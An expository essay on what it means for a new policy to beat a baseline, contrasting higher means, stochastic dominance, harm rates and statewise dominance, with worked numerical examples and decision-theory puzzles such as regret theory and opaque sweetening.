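# Better outcome distribution or better outcomes case by case: what it means to improve on a baseline policy

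## Four ways to say that a new policy beats a baseline

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do. The term is most common in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. As Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent repeatedly uses its policy to pick an action and then receives an observation from its environment, with the goal of maximizing the expected sum of rewards. One complete run is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. A hospital's rule for treating tuberculosis, the layout of a website or a version of a chatbot can also be called a policy. The baseline is the policy already in place, which the new one would replace.

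People can mean different things when they say that a new policy beats the baseline. A new policy can produce more high scores and fewer low ones, wherever the line between high and low is drawn, while most users do worse than they would have under the baseline. This can happen even with only ten users and no measurement error.

### Columns and rows

We compare policies on cases, which can be episodes, users, prompts or patients. Each case has an outcome, a number that is higher when the case goes better. In reinforcement learning, the outcome is the return. A policy's outcome distribution shows how often each outcome occurs, but not which cases had it. We usually write the distribution as a cumulative distribution function, F(t), which is the share of cases with an outcome of t or lower. If three users in ten score 4 or less, F(4) = 0.3.

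A distribution contains more information than its average, since two actions can have the same expected return but very different risks. Some researchers therefore model the full distribution of returns and compute the mean from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this approach as distributional reinforcement learning.

But even the full distribution doesn't show how the new policy changes each person's outcome. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example in which a company tests two versions of a page, and each version gets a click from half of the users who see it. Here is the example with four users, where 1 means a click and 0 means no click. The last two columns show two possible sets of outcomes for the new page.

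| User | Baseline | New page, if nobody changes | New page, if everybody changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The column totals are the same, two clicks in four, which is enough here to determine each policy's outcome distribution. The rows show the joint distribution, which is how baseline outcomes are paired with new outcomes. Shuffling a column can change these pairs without changing its total. In the third column, no user does worse with the new page than with the baseline, but in the fourth, users 1 and 2 do.

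In a real test, each user sees only one version, so the company can estimate the distribution of outcomes in each column but has to guess how the outcomes pair up in each row. The definitions are easier to state if we assume that the whole table is visible and that each case has one definite outcome under each policy.

### The four claims

X is a case's outcome under the baseline, and Y is the same case's outcome under the new policy. E is the average over cases, and P is the share of cases, or equivalently the probability for a case drawn at random.

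The commonest claim is a higher mean:

E[Y] > E[X]

A more demanding one is first-order stochastic dominance, or distributional dominance for short:

P(Y ≥ t) ≥ P(X ≥ t) for every threshold t

Pick any pass mark you like, and the new policy gets at least as large a share of cases over it. If F is the baseline's cumulative distribution function and G the new policy's, the same condition is G(t) ≤ F(t) for every t. (The sign turns round because F and G measure the share at or *below* the mark.) Shaked and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Stochastic Orders*, give a further version in terms of quantiles. The p-quantile, F⁻¹(p), is the score at position p when the cases stand in order from worst to best, so that the 0.5-quantile is the median. Distributional dominance then means

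G⁻¹(p) ≥ F⁻¹(p) for every p between 0 and 1

When both policies have the same number of cases, we can sort each policy's scores from worst to best and check that the new policy's score is at least as good as the baseline's at every position.

The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces the use of this idea in some form to 1932 and its wide use to 1969–1970. Lehmann's *Ordered Families of Distributions* (1955) is an early treatment in statistics. In machine learning, *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the definition to the returns of an expert and a learner. It penalises violations because the full condition is hard to enforce during learning. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues trained language models under a relaxed form of the condition in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026).

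Both of these claims depend on the columns alone. The next one needs the rows. The harm rate is the share of cases that do worse under the new policy than the same cases would have done under the baseline:

harm rate = P(Y < X)

A claim of a low harm rate means that the share of users who do worse under the new policy than under the baseline stays below some small limit. Kallus calls this share the fraction negatively affected, and *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) uses "treatment harm rate" for the version with only good and bad outcomes. "Harm" here is comparative, so a user who goes from 9.5 to 9 counts as harmed, while a user who scores 1 under both policies does not. The size of the loss doesn't matter. The harm rate can also easily be well above zero when the average has not changed. If the four combinations of click and no click under the old and new pages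 are equally common, the average effect of the new page is zero, but a quarter of the users lose their click.

The strongest claim is that no case is worse:

Y ≥ X in every case

This is a harm rate of zero. It is called statewise dominance when the cases are possible states of the world, and a Pareto improvement when the cases are people and at least one of them gains.

### Ten users

Under the baseline, user 1 scores 1, user 2 scores 2, and so on up to user 10. The new policy raises user 1's score to 10.5 and lowers everyone else's by half a point.

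| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| New policy | 10.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Change | +9.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When sorted, the new scores are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and so on up to 10.5. Each is half a point above the baseline score of the same rank, since the baseline scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The mean rises from 5.5 to 6. With a pass mark of 5.3, five users pass under the baseline and six under the new policy. With a pass mark of 5.8, five pass under each. At every pass mark, at least as many users pass under the new policy as under the baseline, so the new policy dominates the baseline distributionally.

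Its harm rate is 90%. Every place in the ranking is worth more than before, but User 1 has moved from the bottom to the top, and each of the other nine users has dropped one place and lost points as a result. User 7, for example, drops from seventh place, counting from the bottom, to sixth, and goes from 7 points to 6.5.

The new policy may be the right choice, since the losses are only half a point each and the 9.5-point gain outweighs them by five points in total. But a user who hears that the new policy does at least as well at every level, and concludes that their own score will not fall, is wrong nine times out of ten.

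### Which claims imply which

Three other policies for the same ten users help to separate the claims.

| New policy | Mean (baseline: 5.5) | Dominates the baseline? | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 gets 10.5, everyone else loses 0.5 | 6.0 | yes | 90% |
| Everyone gains 0.5 | 6.0 | yes | 0% |
| Everyone gets 6 | 6.0 | no | 40% |
| User 10 drops to 0.5, everyone else gains 0.5 | 5.0 | no | 10% |

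The policy that lifts user 1 harms the other nine users, yet it has exactly the same outcome distribution as the policy that lifts everyone, 1.5 to 10.5 in steps of one. So no statistic computed from the distributions can tell the two policies apart.

If the new policy makes no case worse, its outcome distribution dominates the baseline's, because every case that met a given pass mark under the baseline still meets it. Dominance in turn implies a mean at least as high. Shaked and Shanthikumar prove that if one policy dominates another and their means are equal, their distributions are identical. Dominance therefore implies a strictly higher mean whenever the distributions differ.

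The reverse implications fail. Giving everyone a 6 raises the mean but does not dominate the baseline, under which four users reached 7. Shaked and Shanthikumar report a result of Brockett and Kahane that no finite number of inequalities between moments (the mean, the mean square, the mean cube and so on) can establish dominance.

A low harm rate guarantees neither a higher mean nor dominance. The policy that drops user 10 to 0.5 improves outcomes for nine users in ten, but its sorted scores run from 0.5 to 9.5, half a point below the baseline in every place, so the baseline dominates it. A low harm rate does limit how far dominance can fail. Only a case that got worse can fall from above a pass mark to below it, so the share of cases above any mark drops by at most the harm rate. A low harm rate doesn't limit the fall in the mean, because the few cases that get worse can lose any amount.

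A series of updates can also leave everyone worse off even if each update has a low harm rate. Suppose a developer repeats the last policy in the table ten times, and each time the user at the top drops 9.5 points to the bottom while the other nine gain half a point. Each update has a harm rate of 10%. Over the ten updates, every user falls once and gains nine times, for a net change of −9.5 + 4.5 = −5 points. If the developer instead repeats the ten-user example, lifting the user at the bottom each time, everyone ends up five points better off after ten updates, even though each update harms nine users in ten.

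*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) presents a related puzzle about three policies, using invented figures for tuberculosis. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave at most half of the patients worse off and at least half better off. The same holds for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. So a doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of the patients worse off than no treatment. A higher mean, distributional dominance and "no case worse" cannot produce such a cycle, because if B beats A and C beats B in one of those senses, C also beats A in that sense.

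### What dominance delivers

Economists care about distributional dominance mainly because of what it settles about preferences. A utility function u turns an outcome into a value, and it is increasing if a higher outcome never has a lower value. The central theorem is that the new policy dominates the baseline if and only if

E[u(Y)] ≥ E[u(X)] for every increasing utility function u

In the ten-user example, for any increasing function u, u(1.5) is at least u(1), u(2.5) is at least u(2), and so on up to u(10.5) and u(10). Adding these ten inequalities and dividing by ten shows that the average of u under the new policy is at least its average under the baseline.

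For the general case, Shaked and Shanthikumar start with functions that jump from 0 to 1 at some threshold. The expected value of such a function is the share of cases past the threshold, and dominance makes that share at least as large under the new policy. The inequality also holds for sums of these step functions, provided each step has a height of zero or more. Any increasing function is a limit of such sums, so the inequality holds for it too, as long as the expected values exist.

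MIT's 2010 lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* prove the other direction in one step. If dominance fails, there is a threshold that more cases exceed under the baseline than under the new policy. Let u be 1 above that threshold and 0 elsewhere. Then u is an increasing utility function with a higher expected value under the baseline.

So when a new policy dominates the baseline, evaluators can agree that it is better without agreeing about risk. In the ten-user example, a cautious evaluator who values a score by its logarithm, so that points at the bottom matter most, sees the average rise from 1.51 to 1.64. A gambler who values a score by its square, so that points at the top matter most, sees it rise from 38.5 to 44.25. A policy that gives everyone a 6 has the same mean as the new policy but does not dominate the baseline, and the two evaluators disagree about it. The cautious evaluator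 values it at 1.79, more than the new policy, while the gambler values it at 36, less than the baseline.

In the same example, whether giving everyone a 6 raises the average depends on whether we average the scores or their squares, so comparing means requires knowing which scale is right. Distributional dominance doesn't require this, because it holds under any increasing change of scale. The harm rate depends only on which of two outcomes is better, so it too is unaffected by an increasing change of scale, as long as different scores stay different. Sawant and Stensrud can therefore define it for outcomes like death, abandoned treatment and cure, which have an order but no natural numerical values.

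The theorem is sometimes worded misleadingly. According to a remark in the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), an upward shift in a lottery, in the sense of stochastic dominance, "makes all agents better off". This is true of agents who each face the whole lottery, so someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten users should accept the new policy, cautious or not. But the remark seems to be about the ten users themselves, and it is false for them. User 7 already knows which row of the table is theirs, and the value in that row has fallen from 7 to 6.5, which is not a gain under any increasing utility function.

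## Why a better distribution can leave most cases worse off

In the ten-user example, the score at every place in the ranking rose by half a point, even though nine of the ten users lost half a point. This is possible because distributional dominance compares the scores at each place, and the user in a given place can differ between the two policies.

### Swapping scores

If two users trade their new scores, the number of users above any pass mark stays the same. The distribution doesn't change, so neither does any comparison based only on the distribution. This property is called anonymity, and it is often useful. Someone who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous replies may not care which prompts cause them. Chittepu and colleagues score replies by their cost and compare a language model's cost distribution with that of a reference model. Moving costs from one prompt to another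 doesn't affect the result if the overall distribution stays the same.

There are 3,628,800 ways to assign the ten new scores to the ten users, and every one of them dominates the baseline. Exactly one leaves nobody worse off. User 10 needs at least 10 points and so must get the 10.5, user 9 must then get the 9.5, and so on down. Exactly one makes nine users lose, and it is the policy that lifts user 1 to the top. The average harm rate across all assignments is 45%, and in about 14% of them more than half of the users lose. These figures only count possibilities. A real policy doesn't assign scores at random, and a user who did well under the baseline will usually do well again.

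### Strassen's theorem

A coupling is a joint distribution that pairs the outcomes of two policies while leaving each policy's own distribution unchanged. Each of the 3,628,800 assignments gives one. Volker Strassen proved in 1965 that dominance is equivalent to the existence of a particular kind of coupling:

The new policy dominates the baseline if and only if some coupling (X′, Y′) has Y′ ≥ X′ with probability 1.

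When outcomes are single numbers, the proof is short. Soo (2015), in *A monotone isomorphism theorem*, gives it by means of the quantile coupling. Draw a number U at random between 0 and 1, and read off the score at position U in each policy's ranking:

X′ = F⁻¹(U) and Y′ = G⁻¹(U)

X′ has the baseline's distribution, because F⁻¹(U) ≤ x exactly when U ≤ F(x), which has probability F(x). Likewise, Y′ has the new policy's distribution. If the new policy dominates, then G⁻¹(p) ≥ F⁻¹(p) at every position p, so Y′ ≥ X′ for every value of U. Conversely, if no case gets worse, the new distribution dominates.

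In the ten-user example, any U between 0.6 and 0.7 pairs a baseline score of 7 with a new score of 7.5. The quantile coupling as a whole corresponds to the policy that raises every user's score by half a point.

So dominance guarantees that there is some pairing in which no case is worse off, but the actual pairing may not be that one. The proof uses the same U for both policies, which amounts to assuming that every case keeps its rank, whereas a real policy can move cases up and down the ranking.

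It is easy to mistake a better distribution for better outcomes case by case, because mathematicians often replace two random quantities with coupled copies and argue as if one were always at least as large as the other. This works for a mean or a pass rate, which is the same under every coupling. But the harm rate depends on the coupling, so proving something about it under a convenient coupling doesn't prove it under the real one.

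Strassen's theorem also covers outcomes that can't all be ranked against each other. Suppose each reply gets one score for helpfulness and one for safety, and counts as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both. Dominance then requires the new policy to give every "increasing" set of outcomes at least as much probability as the baseline does. A set is increasing if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome at least as good. *Coupling Probability Distributions* (Jukna and Sergeev, 2025) proves the theorem for finitely many outcomes. The proof puts as much probability as possible on pairs where the new outcome is at least as good as the baseline one, then shows that if any probability were left over, changing the pairs would make it possible to add more.

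When replies are scored on two scales, comparing the distributions on each scale separately isn't enough to show that the two policies' replies can be paired with no loss on either scale. Suppose half of the baseline's replies score (1, 1) and half score (0, 0), while half of the new policy's replies score (1, 0) and half score (0, 1). The two policies have identical distributions on each scale. But the new policy never scores (1, 1), so anyone who had a (1, 1) reply gets a lower score on one scale, however the replies are paired.

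### How high and how low the harm rate can be

Two outcome distributions don't determine the harm rate, but they put a lower bound on it. As we saw, the share of cases above any threshold t drops by at most the harm rate, so the harm rate is at least the largest drop, P(X > t) − P(Y > t), over all t. *A Unified Stability Theory for Classical and Monotone Markov Chains* (Kamihigashi and Stachurski, 2024) proves that some coupling has a harm rate equal to this bound. Under dominance, the share doesn't drop at any threshold, so the bound is 0 and some coupling has a harm rate of 0, which is Strassen's theorem.

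For the maximum, look for cases that cannot have lost. A case that scores t or less under the baseline and t or more under the new policy is one of them. Since no group can exceed 100% of the cases, the overlap between "t or less before" and "t or more now" is at least P(X ≤ t) + P(Y ≥ t) − 1, which equals P(X ≤ t) − P(Y < t). That gives

highest possible harm rate = 1 − the largest value, over t, of [P(X ≤ t) − P(Y < t)]

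In the ten-user example, seven users score 7 or less under the baseline and six of the new scores are below 7, so the gap at t = 7 is 10%. The gap is also 10% at t = 1, and no threshold gives a larger one. The highest possible harm rate is therefore 90%, and the policy that lifts user 1 produces exactly that rate.

The "strictly below" in the formula matters when there are ties. If everyone scores 6 under both policies, P(X ≤ 6) is 1 and P(Y < 6) is 0, so the formula correctly gives a maximum harm rate of 0. Using P(Y ≤ t) instead would give 100%.

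To show that no better formula is possible, let s be the largest gap, and suppose the worst-off share s of cases moves to the top of the new ranking while every other case moves down by s. Among those other cases, one with a baseline score of t had a rank of at most F(t), so its new rank is at most F(t) − s. Because the gap at t is no larger than s, at least a share F(t) − s of the new scores lies below t. The case's new score is therefore at most t. Moving these cases down by slightly more than s breaks any ties, so the harm rate can be as close to 1 − s as we like.

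Andrey Kolmogorov posed the underlying problem about the sum of two random quantities, and Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. Limits of this kind are now usually called Makarov bounds. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) works out when a policy can reach them. If either policy's scores are discrete, some coupling has exactly the maximum harm rate. With continuous scores, couplings may only get close to it.

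One example in the paper amounts to comparing two policies with the same uniform distribution of outcomes. The harm rate, meaning the share of users who do worse under the new policy, can then be arbitrarily close to 100%. If 1,000 users have scores from 1 to 1,000, moving the bottom user to the top and everyone else down one place costs 99.9% of users a point but leaves the distribution unchanged. The harm rate can't reach 100%, because the mean would fall if every user lost.

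Zhang and Richardson also correct an earlier formula for the share of people harmed, which mishandled ties. In their example, the possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, where higher is better. Without treatment, 30%, 20% and 50% of people get these outcomes, and with treatment, 70%, 10% and 20%. The treatment has the worse distribution, and it harms between 40% and 70% of people. The older formula gives a minimum of 20%, which is true but lower than it needs to be.

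Data on individuals can narrow the range. Kallus shows how to compute its limits within groups of similar people and then average them. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) does something similar for each route by which a treatment acts. In one of that paper's simulations, the average effect is clearly positive, at 1.22, but some individuals are still worse off.

### Bell curves

Suppose baseline scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the new policy shifts the whole curve up by d > 0. The new policy then dominates the baseline. The gap P(X ≤ t) − P(Y < t) is largest halfway between the two means, where it equals 2Φ(d/2) − 1, with Φ the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The highest possible harm rate is 1 minus this largest gap, or 2Φ(−d/2).

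The last two columns below give the harm rate if we also assume that each case's old and new scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0 or 0.9.

| Difference in means (d) | Lowest possible harm rate | Highest possible harm rate | Bivariate normal, correlation 0 | Bivariate normal, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 96% | 47% | 41% |
| 1 | 0% | 62% | 24% | 1% |
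| 2 | 0% | 32% | 8% | under 0.01% |

Only an unusual pairing leaves 96% of cases worse off. The lowest-scoring 4% of cases move to the top, gaining about 4.4 standard deviations each on average, and everyone else loses an average of 0.08. This can't happen if the pairs are bivariate normal, because the change in score, Y − X, is then also normal with a mean of d, so more than half of the cases gain whatever the correlation. But *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) points out that a randomized trial reveals only the two separate distributions, and two normal distributions can come from pairs that are not bivariate normal.

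If the bivariate normal assumption is right, a policy that raises scores by a tenth of a standard deviation leaves about 41% of cases worse off, even with a correlation of 0.9. With the same correlation, an improvement of a full standard deviation leaves only about 1% worse off, although the distributions alone are consistent with as many as 62%.

### Success and failure

Many evaluations record only success or failure. Let the baseline succeed in a share p of cases and the new policy in a share q. There is just one threshold that matters, so any rise in the success rate is distributional dominance. A case loses only if it was a success and becomes a failure, which engineers call a negative flip. There cannot be more of these than there were successes under the baseline, or than there are failures under the new policy. Hence

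highest possible harm rate = min(p, 1 − q)

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and its replacement answers 750 correctly. The replacement may have kept all 700 and gained 50. Or it may have lost 250 of the 700 and gained all 300 that the old model got wrong, since 700 − 250 + 300 is also 750. The two success rates determine only the difference between gains and losses, which is 50 prompts here, so any number of losses from 0 to 250 is possible.

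Lindvall (1999) notes in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination* that requiring that no case gets worse doesn't reduce the largest possible share of cases that stay the same. In this example, the least disruptive pairing has no negative flips and leaves 950 of the 1,000 results unchanged.

With only two outcomes, a dominating policy can never harm a majority. If the success rate is p under the baseline and q under the new policy, the harm rate is at most min(p, 1 − q), which is at most one half when q is at least p. This limit rises with the number of levels on the scale. Let X be the outcome under the baseline and Y the outcome under the new policy. If X takes k different values, some value t accounts for at least 1/k of the cases. Dominance means that P(Y < t) is no larger than P(X < t), so the share of cases with X ≤ t and Y ≥ t, none of which are harmed, is at least P(X = t).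 The harm rate is therefore at most 1 − 1/k, which is 80% on a five-star scale. A change that looks harmless to most people when the evaluator records only pass or fail may leave most of them worse off on a finer scale.

### Nine in ten gain and the distribution gets worse

A worse distribution can also leave most cases better off. The earlier policy, which drops user 10 to 0.5 and gives everyone else an extra half point, benefits nine users in ten, but the baseline's distribution dominates the policy's.

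This policy has the lowest harm rate possible for its distribution. One user scored above 9.5 under the baseline and nobody does now, so at least one user in ten must lose. Taking half a point from everyone would produce the same distribution with a harm rate of 100%. The harm rate can be anywhere from 0% to 90% for the better distribution (1.5 to 10.5) and from 10% to 100% for the worse one (0.5 to 9.5), so we can't tell from a harm rate between 10% and 90% which of the two we have. If the ten users voted on each change out of self-interest, they would vote nine to one against the policy that lifts user 1 and nine to one for the policy that severely harms user 10.

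### Beating somebody else's score

Another common comparison is the probability that a case drawn at random under the new policy has a better outcome than a different case drawn independently under the baseline. Names for this win probability include the D-value and the probability of superiority. Under dominance, it is at least one half if ties count as half a win. We can show this by using the quantile coupling to lower the new scores until they have the baseline's distribution. Lowering the scores can't increase the win probability, and afterward it is exactly one half because both draws come independently from the same distribution.

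New scores can beat baseline scores in most pairings even when most users don't beat their own baseline. With the ten users, there are 100 ways to pair a new score with a baseline score. The new score of 1.5 beats one baseline score, 2.5 beats two, and so on up to 10.5, which beats all ten, so the new score is higher in 55 of the 100 pairs. But only one of the ten users scores higher than their own baseline.

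A result from Fay and colleagues shows that the win probability is itself an anonymous measure. As *Who's Winning?* (2026) restates it, the win probability equals one half plus the expected difference in quantile between the two groups. Measured against the baseline ranking, user 1 rises 95 percentage points, from the middle of the bottom tenth to the very top, and the other nine users each fall by 5. User 1's gain exceeds their combined loss of 45 points, so the average change is a rise of 5 points. Adding that to one half gives a win probability of 55%.

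Eugene Demidenko made this mistake in the article that Greenland and colleagues were responding to, where he described the D-value as the proportion of patients who get worse after treatment. His example was a diet drug whose users ended up one pound lighter on average than people on a placebo. When a person on the drug was paired at random with a person on the placebo, the one on the drug was heavier 48.6% of the time. But if the drug takes a pound off everyone, the proportion who get worse is zero.

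The error can also make a policy that harms most people look beneficial. Greenland and colleagues give an example with three equally common scores under each policy. With the scale reversed so that higher is better, the scores are 1, 3 and 5 under the baseline and 2, 4 and 6 under the new policy. The new policy has the higher score in two-thirds of independent pairings. Nobody loses if everyone gains a point, a third lose if people's old and new scores are independent, and two-thirds lose if 1 becomes 6, 3 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 4.

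A treatment can win most independent pairings and still harm most patients. This reversal is called Hand's paradox, after the statistician David Hand. For two bell curves of equal width, it can occur whenever the means differ by less than 1.35 standard deviations, where 2Φ(−d/2) falls to one half. Just below that difference, the new policy wins 83% of independent pairings, but the two distributions are still compatible with most people being worse off. According to *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), ensuring that the two measures agree requires strong assumptions, such as a treatment effect that is the same for everyone.

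If the same person's old and new scores were statistically independent, the harm rate would equal the chance that a randomly drawn new score is lower than an independently drawn old one. Greenland and colleagues call this assumption untenable and expect a strong positive correlation, since a person has the same age, sex and genome under either treatment. But most people can be worse off even when the correlation is strong. In a 100-user version of the ten-user example, baseline scores run from 1 to 100, and the new policy raises the lowest score to 100.5 and lowers every other score by half a point. The correlation between old and new scores is 0.94 and the new policy dominates, but 99 of the 100 users are worse off.

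## Statewise dominance and the single decision maker

The cases in a comparison can be different users, or they can be different ways events could turn out for one person, who will live through only one of them. Decision theorists call these possibilities states of the world. Apart from the person's own choice, a state settles everything that affects the outcome, such as how a coin lands. An act, or gamble, gives one outcome in each state.

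The new gamble statewise dominates the baseline when its outcome is at least as good as the baseline's in every state. It then also dominates distributionally, as does any change that makes no case worse.

This holds only if the choice doesn't change how likely the states are. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, illustrate why with an air-raid siren. A fatalist reasons that they will either die in the raid or survive it, and that either way they would rather not spend the time in an uncomfortable shelter. Suppose survival is worth 100 points and staying out of the shelter 1, and the chance of survival is 99% inside and 80% outside. Staying out is one point better whether the fatalist lives or dies, but it gives only an 80% chance of scoring 100 or more, compared with 99% in the shelter. Sheltering changes the odds of the two states, so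 comparing the options within each state is misleading. From here on, we assume that the choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states.

Distributional dominance doesn't imply statewise dominance. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, show this with one toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1 | $3 |
| New gamble | $4 | $2 |

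The new gamble pays $2 or $4, each a dollar more than the baseline's $1 or $3, so it dominates distributionally. But if the coin lands tails, the new gamble pays $2, when the baseline would have paid $3. Francis and Gustafsson think that anyone who likes money must choose the new gamble anyway.

### Relabelling the coin

The argument for their view uses a third gamble that swaps the baseline's payoffs, paying $3 on heads and $1 on tails.

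1. The new gamble is better than the swapped baseline, because it pays a dollar more on heads and a dollar more on tails.
2. The swapped baseline is exactly as good as the original one, because both give a one-in-two chance of $1 and a one-in-two chance of $3.
3. So the new gamble is better than the original baseline.

The first step uses statewise dominance. The second uses the idea that only the chances of outcomes matter, which Russell calls Stochasticism in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. The third uses transitivity, by which anything better than one of two equally good gambles is also better than the other.

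The same reasoning covers the ten-user example if we replace the users with the faces of a ten-sided die. The new gamble then pays 10.5 on face 1 and half a point less than the baseline on every other face. If we relabel the baseline so that it pays 10 on face 1, 1 on face 2, 2 on face 3 and so on, the chance of each payoff stays the same, and the new gamble pays half a point more than the relabelled baseline on every face. One person rolling the die should therefore take the new gamble, although it will probably pay them half a point less than the original baseline would have. When outcomes are numbers, by Strassen's theorem, a suitable relabelling exists whenever one gamble distributionally dominates another, provided we can divide the states finely enough.

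The premise of statewise dominance is hard to deny when the states are independent of the choice. As Russell points out, every reason to choose the dominated gamble is at least as strong a reason to choose the other one.

Stochasticism is plausible only if the outcomes include everything the chooser cares about. Someone hedging a bet on heads made elsewhere, for example, has good reason to care which face pays the larger sum. This may look like a problem for Stochasticism, but the table leaves out the other bet. Once we add that bet to each outcome, swapping the faces changes the chances of the outcomes, and Stochasticism no longer implies that the two versions are equally good.

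### Regret

A chooser might care how the rejected gamble would have turned out. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built a theory of choice, regret theory, on this idea in 1982, as did David Bell. In regret theory, the chooser compares the two gambles within each state, and one large difference can count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

Here is a simple version of the rule. In each state, take the difference between the two outcomes, square it and keep its sign. Then average over the states. In the coin example, the new gamble scores 9 on heads and −1 on tails, so the regret-averse chooser takes it. With two equally likely states, this rule never conflicts with distributional dominance, because the dominating gamble has the higher mean and so its gain in one state must exceed any loss in the other. With three states it can:

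| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New gamble | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Squared difference, with sign | +1.21 | +1.21 | −3.61 |

The new gamble pays 1.1, 2.1 or 3.1 with equal chances, so it dominates the baseline in distribution. But the bottom row adds up to −1.19, so the regret-averse chooser keeps the baseline to avoid the large loss in state 3. Quiggin (1990), in *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory*, proved that regret theory in general requires such violations of distributional dominance. The dominance rule that fits the theory settles more choices than statewise dominance and fewer than distributional dominance.

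However, regret theory isn't the same as preferring a low harm rate. In the table, the chooser turns down a gamble that does better in two of the three states. With the ten-sided die, the same chooser accepts a gamble that does worse on nine of the ten faces, because the single gain contributes 90.25 and the nine losses contribute only 2.25 in total.

The best case for regret theory starts from the fact that regret is a real and predictable feeling. Someone who receives $2 and learns that they could have had $3 is in a different position from someone who receives $2 and learns that they could have had $1. It would be odd to plan for every other foreseeable disappointment but not this one. But that is a reason to describe the outcomes more fully. For Russell, an outcome includes every respect in which things can go better or worse, so "$2 with regret" and "$2 with relief" are different outcomes.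 A gamble that dominates in dollars may not dominate once we include these feelings, so someone who cares about them can turn it down without violating Stochasticism.

If the chooser will never find out what the other gamble would have paid, there may be no such feeling to include. A regret theorist who still wants it to matter how outcomes line up state by state has to give up transitivity. Consider three gambles that pay (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) in three equally likely states. The squaring rule ranks the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Someone who starts with the second gamble would pay a little to swap it for the first, a little more to swap that for the third, and a little more to get back to the second.

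Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, accepts this consequence. For choices between two acts, Sugden's axioms resemble those from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility theory, but omit transitivity. When more than two acts are available, the preference between any two can depend on the others. This helps when all three gambles are on offer together, but someone who takes offers one pair at a time, without looking ahead, will still pay to end up with the gamble they started with.

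### Two boxes and a dollar

A different objection concerns people who can't rank every pair of outcomes. Someone may have no preference between a ski vacation and a beach vacation, and still have none if the ski vacation comes with an extra dollar. They don't value the two equally, because then the dollar would break the tie. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". Bales and colleagues consider it perfectly rational. They also argue that complete preferences would have to cover infinitely many possible outcomes, which is more than a finite mind can keep consistent.

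Hare's puzzle is known as opaque sweetening, and *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* presents it using vacation vouchers. A fair coin toss determines which of two closed boxes gets the ski voucher, and the beach voucher goes in the other. The chooser knows that the right-hand box also contains a dollar.

| | Ski voucher is on the right | Beach voucher is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | ski + $1 | beach + $1 |
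| Left box | beach | ski |

The right box offers the same chances of the same vacations, plus a dollar, so it dominates distributionally. But the chooser does not prefer the right box's contents to the left's in either column. Distributional dominance therefore conflicts with a principle that Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality: if you can rationally lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over the other's in every state, you can rationally lack a preference for that gamble over the other.

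Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle, Competitiveness, which permits an act if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They compare the puzzle with a game that has only one box, which is equally likely to contain either voucher. The chooser can take the box with or without a dollar. Refusing the dollar would be irrational, since it makes things worse whichever voucher is inside. Each outcome has the same chance as in the two-box game, yet Bales and colleagues think a rational person may treat the two games differently, because with two boxes, getting the dollar always means getting a different vacation.

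Before deciding who is right, we need to define distributional dominance carefully for cases where some outcomes can't be ranked. In an example of Russell's, a writer wants good coffee and a quiet room, and can't rank one above the other. One café provides both two-thirds of the time and is closed the rest of the time, which wastes most of the day. Another provides both, only the coffee, or only the quiet room, each a third of the time. For each possible outcome, the first café is at least as likely as the second to give the writer something at least as good as that outcome. Yet the writer could sensibly prefer the second café because it never wastes the day.

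Checking one outcome at a time misses the standard "at least one of coffee and quiet", which the first café meets two-thirds of the time and the second always meets. The definition that Francis and Gustafsson use has this flaw. The stricter test described earlier avoids it here by checking every increasing set of outcomes, although Russell shows that even this test can fail for some infinite sets of outcomes. We can pair each vacation with the same vacation plus a dollar, so the right box passes the stricter test, and the conflict with Statewise Maximality does not depend on the flawed definition.

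### What a better-informed chooser would want

Hare gives an argument for letting people take the left box. If you looked inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them, whatever you saw. You already know this, so surely you may now adopt the attitude of your better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson call this the Argument from Full Information.

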